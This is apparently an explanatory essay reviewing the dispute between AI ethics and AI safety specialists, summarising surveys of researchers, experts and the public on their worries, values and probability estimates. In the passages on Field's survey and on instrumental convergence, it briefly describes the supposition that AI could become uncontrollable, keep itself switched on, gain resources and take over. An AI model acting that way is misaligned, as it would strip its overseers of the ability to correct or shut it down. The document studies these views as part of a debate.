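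Some critics of the safety camp think extinction is improbable, and others object to the moral reasoning behind concern about it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a rogue superintelligence would run into many physical limits, so preventing suffering that existing technology can cause should come first. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises longtermism, the idea that effects on the far future should outweigh present needs such as building a hospital. It also objects to treating superintelligence as inevitable.

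### What each camp holds against the other

Bristow and colleagues collected the complaints on both sides. They consider the picture of two opposed camps a caricature, but think it needs describing because it influences the debate.

| Subject | Complaints from the ethics camp | Complaints from the safety camp |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Safety specialists believe industry hype, put probabilities on disasters without data and don't explain how AI would cause one | Ethics specialists dismiss uncontrollable AI without good arguments, although capabilities grow unpredictably and nobody can guarantee an AI's goals |
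| Background and ideas | Safety specialists are mostly affluent, highly educated white men, and some of their ideas have roots in eugenics | The charge about eugenics lumps together separate ideas and doesn't affect the case for preventing a catastrophe |
| Conduct | Safety specialists wave away bias as a "pet issue" and ignore the expertise of those who study it | Ethics specialists use insults such as "fearmongering" and punish people for raising concerns in good faith |
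| Resources | Extinction attracts money, students and regulators' attention that present harms need | Some deny that the safety camp has more resources |

Many of these complaints are about how people behave, and some could be true on both sides at once. For example, a field can have too few women and also be right about a danger. Bristow and colleagues don't estimate how many specialists share each complaint, and they withhold some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check every complaint.

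AI ethics and AI safety specialists also agree on a good deal. Both groups think technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously, want regulation, and support many of the same policies.

They mainly argue that two camps are too few to describe specialists' views. They list nine other questions on which specialists disagree, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models are a serious risk, and whether companies profit from talk of extinction. Even if each question had only two possible answers, there would be 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The groups they name outside both camps include security professionals, libertarians, the open-source community and "e/acc", whose members want AI development to accelerate.

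However, the number of possible combinations doesn't show how many specialists hold each one. If the answers to all nine questions correlate strongly, most specialists will hold one of two sets of opinions, and the caricature will be roughly right. Converse called this kind of correlation "constraint" and asked whether ordinary citizens' opinions show it. Bristow and colleagues accept that positions may correlate with the divide, and they know of no comprehensive map of who believes what.

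### Probability, moral values and ideology

Two specialists could disagree about priorities because they give uncontrollable AI different probabilities, have different moral values, or differ in how far left they are politically. According to Bristow and colleagues, the first two matter. The safety camp expects people will eventually be able to build AI that nobody can control, while the ethics camp thinks the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible or zero. The safety camp's work mostly expresses utilitarian values, which aim at the greatest total welfare. The ethics camp's work expresses egalitarian or prioritarian values, which give extra weight to people who are worse off.

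A simple calculation shows how much the probability can matter. About eight billion people are alive. Suppose one project would reduce the chance that AI kills them all by a thousandth of its current value, and another would save 1,000 disadvantaged people from an early death.

- Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% expects the first project to save 8 billion × 0.10 × 0.001 = 800,000 lives.
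- Someone who puts it at 0.001% expects it to save 80.

The first person would prefer the second project only if they valued the 1,000 disadvantaged people more than 800 times as highly as others, while the second person would prefer it even if they valued everyone equally. Two people with the same values can therefore take different sides in the dispute.

Longtermism changes the result. If extinction would also prevent ten trillion future lives, and those lives count equally, then even a 0.001% chance makes the first project worth about 100,000 lives. For someone who counts future people this way, the choice depends mostly on how much those people matter morally and hardly at all on the probability.

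Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found in *Why They Disagree* that optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI disagree more often about causes and forecasts than about values. They used language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, where researchers and executives give long interviews. They paired optimistic speakers with pessimistic ones and looked for the root disagreements, meaning those that don't depend on any other. About 40% concerned what causes what, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, are near opposite extremes on the danger of AI, but both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

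This is good evidence that arguments about the likelihood of extinction are mostly about how the world works. It is weaker evidence about the two camps, because Koçak and colleagues only paired people who were discussing the same risk. Two people can agree completely about extinction and about jobs, yet disagree about which risk should get the next million dollars. That disagreement is central to the dispute between ethics and safety specialists, and comparing arguments one risk at a time would miss it.

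Ideology is the least likely of the three sources to separate the camps. Bristow and colleagues note that both the left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't. Both camps also recruit heavily from universities, so both may lean left. Suppose the camps are equally large, and 85% of ethics specialists and 75% of safety specialists are on the left. Learning that a specialist is on the left would then raise the probability that they belong to the ethics camp from 50% to only 53%.

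Those percentages are invented, and the expert surveys below report no results by ideology. To test whether ideology divides specialists, a survey would have to ask both camps the same political questions. Without such a survey, party divisions among politicians are not evidence that specialists are divided in the same way. Moral values could divide the camps even if a left-right scale did not, because two people on the left can disagree about whether to maximise total welfare or to put the worst-off first.

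### What researchers name as their greatest worry

Most AI researchers belong to neither camp. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, run by a team at University College London in June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. The response rate was 7.6%.

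Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the safety camp's focus on long-term, speculative dangers.

But only 4.5% named bias, the ethics camp's best-known concern, so by the same reasoning the survey would be a corrective to the ethics camp too. Both shares are small mainly because the team sorted the answers into about fifty categories. The next table combines related categories. Its totals are slightly too high because an answer could belong to up to three categories.

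| Worry | Categories included | Share of answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or careless use | Malicious use, misuse, overuse, uncritical use | 26.8% |
| Unfairness, privacy and power | Bias, inequality, privacy, power concentration | 16.2% |
| Control of advanced AI | Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears, disempowerment | 12.0% |
| Misinformation | Misinformation | 8.8% |
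| Jobs | Impact on jobs | 7.1% |

Grouped like this, worries about control are more common than worries about misinformation or jobs. Some of the answers in that row are mild, such as a concern about making important decisions with AI that may not share our interests, so the share of researchers whose main worry is a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI is between 3.4% and 12%. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

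The largest group of answers, those about malicious use, doesn't clearly belong to either camp. Respondents could have meant phone scams or engineered viruses, and Karanam reports that few gave specifics.

#### What a single choice can show

A question that allows only one answer doesn't measure how worried respondents are about each risk. Researchers who named misinformation may worry almost as much about extinction, or not at all.

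A 2023 survey that asked a different question gives a very different impression: roughly 40% of the thousands of AI researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts gave catastrophic outcomes a probability above 10%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that survey for treating researchers as forecasters and for bringing up extinction itself instead of letting researchers raise it. The criticism is fair, but the two results don't conflict, because a researcher can believe that AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry most about fake news, which is already a problem.

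A single choice also can't show whether the two worries go together. If nobody's answer falls into both categories, the correlation between naming existential risk and naming bias depends only on how common each answer is, whatever people feel:

−√((0.034 × 0.045) / (0.966 × 0.955)) = −0.04

#### Who names which worry

In the survey, women named bias about twice as often as men (8% against 4%), a difference of more than three standard errors. Among the American public, women also attach more importance than men to reducing bias in AI.

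Researchers also differed according to whether they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental tasks) was inevitable. About half did, an attitude AlgorithmWatch objects to, and a quarter did not.

| Named as the greatest worry | Think AGI is inevitable | Don't think so |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |
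| Hype | 2% | 10% |

Expecting AGI thus predicts a catastrophic worry and a present one in the same direction. This is partly because doubters who chose hype could not also name another concern. But if doubters had chosen hype only as often as believers did, and the others had spread their answers in the usual proportions, the share of doubters naming privacy would have risen only from 2% to about 2.2%. More likely, people who expect AI to become powerful take most of its dangers more seriously. Those who expected AGI were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

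Where researchers worked made less difference. Karanam reports that about 3% of those in both universities and industry named existential risk, which counts against the idea that it is mainly a preoccupation of technology companies. Industry researchers more often named hype and jobs.

When researchers could pick several harms from a list, their top three were the same as the British public's: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The two groups differed much more on whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Nine percent of the researchers said they do, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate national survey.

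### Experts who see a tool and experts who see an agent

Field asked 111 experts, mostly academics, how far they agreed with nine statements about advanced AI. The answers formed two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They think it won't have goals of its own, people can always switch it off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Experts in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

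Views on these questions seem to be linked, but only loosely. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both (77 + 43 − 100). They may think a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

Safety researchers were much less likely than others to call catastrophic risks overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, so the group probably had only seven people. Most of them came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey. The gap is still too large to be chance, but we would expect people who chose to work on catastrophic risk to believe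 in it.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal would lead an AI to keep itself switched on and gain resources, were less likely to call the risks overstated (−0.23). But it could equally be that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field also gave each participant one of four texts at random, and none clearly changed opinions. This is slight evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation, though a short text is a weak treatment and each group had only a couple of dozen people.

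None of the nine statements mentions bias, privacy or any other present harm, and the survey had no separate category for ethics specialists. The clusters therefore separate people by whether they expect AI to be uncontrollable. An expert who sees AI as a tool might spend a career fighting discrimination or not worry about AI at all.

The 272 experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues rated both kinds of harm, and their answers fit the two-camp picture poorly. When each picked three top concerns from 24, the most popular were:

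- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- concentration of power (23.5%)
- disinformation (22.1%)
- the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%)
- dangerous AI capabilities (21.6%)

Random picking would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the most popular risk was picked only about twice as often as expected by chance. The list also mixes concerns from the AI ethics and AI safety camps.

The experts also gave similar probabilities to the risks that each camp emphasises. Even if governments and companies take sensible, affordable precautions, they gave environmental harm a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, inequality and unemployment 11%, dangerous capabilities 12%, and AI that pursues the wrong goals 9%. However, a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a severe rise in unemployment could cause that without threatening civilisation. Experts also rated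 only the risks they knew about, so each figure comes from a different set of people. The averages can't show whether someone who fears misaligned AI also fears inequality, but Saeri and colleagues have published their data, which could be used to test this among the many experts who rated both risks.

The University College London survey and Field's are about two years old, and AI has advanced so far since then that the shares have probably changed.

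### Influential people and the public

Some AI ethics specialists attribute the safety camp's priorities to privilege. They argue that people who are unlikely to lose a job or be denied a loan because of an algorithm can only imagine AI hurting them if it hurts everyone. If so, fear of uncontrolled AI should be more common among the powerful than among ordinary people.

Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, found something closer to the reverse. They compared 330 Americans, who matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, with the 100 people *Time* named the most influential in AI in 2023. The public feared that AI would get out of control and saw few benefits, while the influential people talked more about regulation and saw many benefits.

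The comparison has a serious weakness, because the two groups answered different questions. Members of the public wrote their hopes and fears on a website before seeing anyone else's. Three of the researchers picked out the influential people's hopes and fears from interviews in *Time*, whose journalists had tailored their questions to each person's work, so a founder who talked about a product may have had fears that never came up. Regulation is also a remedy rather than a fear, and someone may call for it because they worry about losing control.

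Moreira and colleagues suggest that the influential people emphasise regulation to draw attention away from making money. Interviews can't establish that motive, and it is more plausible for some of the hundred than for others, since the list included artists, academics and political advisers as well as 43 chief executives and founders. Academics, younger people and those who weren't billionaires had views closer to the public's.

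Women and people of colour on the *Time* list often held different views from their counterparts in the public sample. A trait that predicts a particular concern among the public may therefore not predict it among the people who shape the debate.

### Whether one camp takes resources from the other

The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi tested whether existential warnings distract individuals from present harms. The ethics camp's complaint is mostly that these warnings distract institutions with limited money and time, such as foundations, legislatures and newspapers.

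Besides hype and the influence of technology executives, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* considers two ways talk of existential risk could distract institutions: companies could steer public discussion towards future risks, and politicians could write laws about future AI instead of present harms.

The paper finds little evidence that such talk has had any of these effects, or that they would necessarily draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than warnings of extinction do. Executives have long been influential in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they used their influence to play down risks. On legislation, the paper cites Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other present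 harms and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Attention to present harms also seems not to have fallen, as Google searches for AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it have stayed steady or grown.

One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and so has a stake in the answer. The evidence about California is strong evidence against the claim about politicians, at least in that state. The evidence about funding is weaker, because funding for AI ethics can grow and still be less than it would have been otherwise.

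Suppose funding for AI ethics rises from $20 million to $30 million while funding for AI safety rises from $50 million to $200 million. If $10 million of the new safety money would otherwise have gone to ethics, ethics has lost a quarter of the funding it could have had. If the safety donors would otherwise have paid for research on pandemics, ethics has lost nothing. The totals are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether safety funding reduces ethics funding. Evidence about individual donors could, such as what foundations cut when they began to fund AI safety.

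Some conflicts over resources are likely in any case. The paper gives the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which helps with present harms but may seem useless to people whose concern is uncontrolled AI. A laboratory with a fixed safety budget would have to choose between this work and work on keeping AI under control.

Bristow and colleagues argue that talk of extinction helps technology companies whether or not the danger is real, because it makes their products sound powerful, attracts recruits and investors, and may lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. This complaint is related to the claim that such talk distracts from present harms, but doesn't depend on it. Some ethics specialists mainly want the safety camp to acknowledge that companies benefit in this way.

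Arvind Narayanan co-wrote one of the 2023 replies to the extinction statement, but said in 2025 that he had been wrong about distraction. He thought the evidence did not support a distraction effect on either individual opinion or the coalitions that lobby for policy. He wrote that the ethics and safety coalitions had often benefited from each other since the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, though they were generally unwilling to work together. The order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the dangers of the most capable models. This is the judgement of a well-placed observer, and nobody has yet tested it systematically.

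Some people in the safety camp complain, conversely, that the ethics camp gets in their way. They say that American conservatives associate the word "safety" with campaigns against bias and misinformation, and stop listening before anyone mentions extinction. They also think the safety agenda helps the ethics agenda more than the reverse. Halting the development of more powerful AI would limit future job losses as well as the risk of extinction, but an unbiased hiring program would do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. The first complaint is plausible, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan shows that officials can dismiss worries about bias and still act on a catastrophic risk.

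### Views that fit neither camp

Narayanan's later work shows that a person's views may fit neither camp well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They expect AI to transform society and to keep improving fast, which many in the safety camp would accept. But they think its effects will arrive only as quickly as people and organisations can change, and they doubt that progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to open-ended ones.

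They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, one of the safety camp's central concerns, but do not conclude that superintelligence must follow. They propose institutional reform and societal resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. A resilient hospital, for instance, could keep working through a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or an AI system that nobody controls.

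The essay shows that someone can take AI's largest effects seriously without adopting the safety camp's forecast, though one essay doesn't show how many specialists think this way. A survey that asked respondents to choose between the two camps would misrepresent people with this view.
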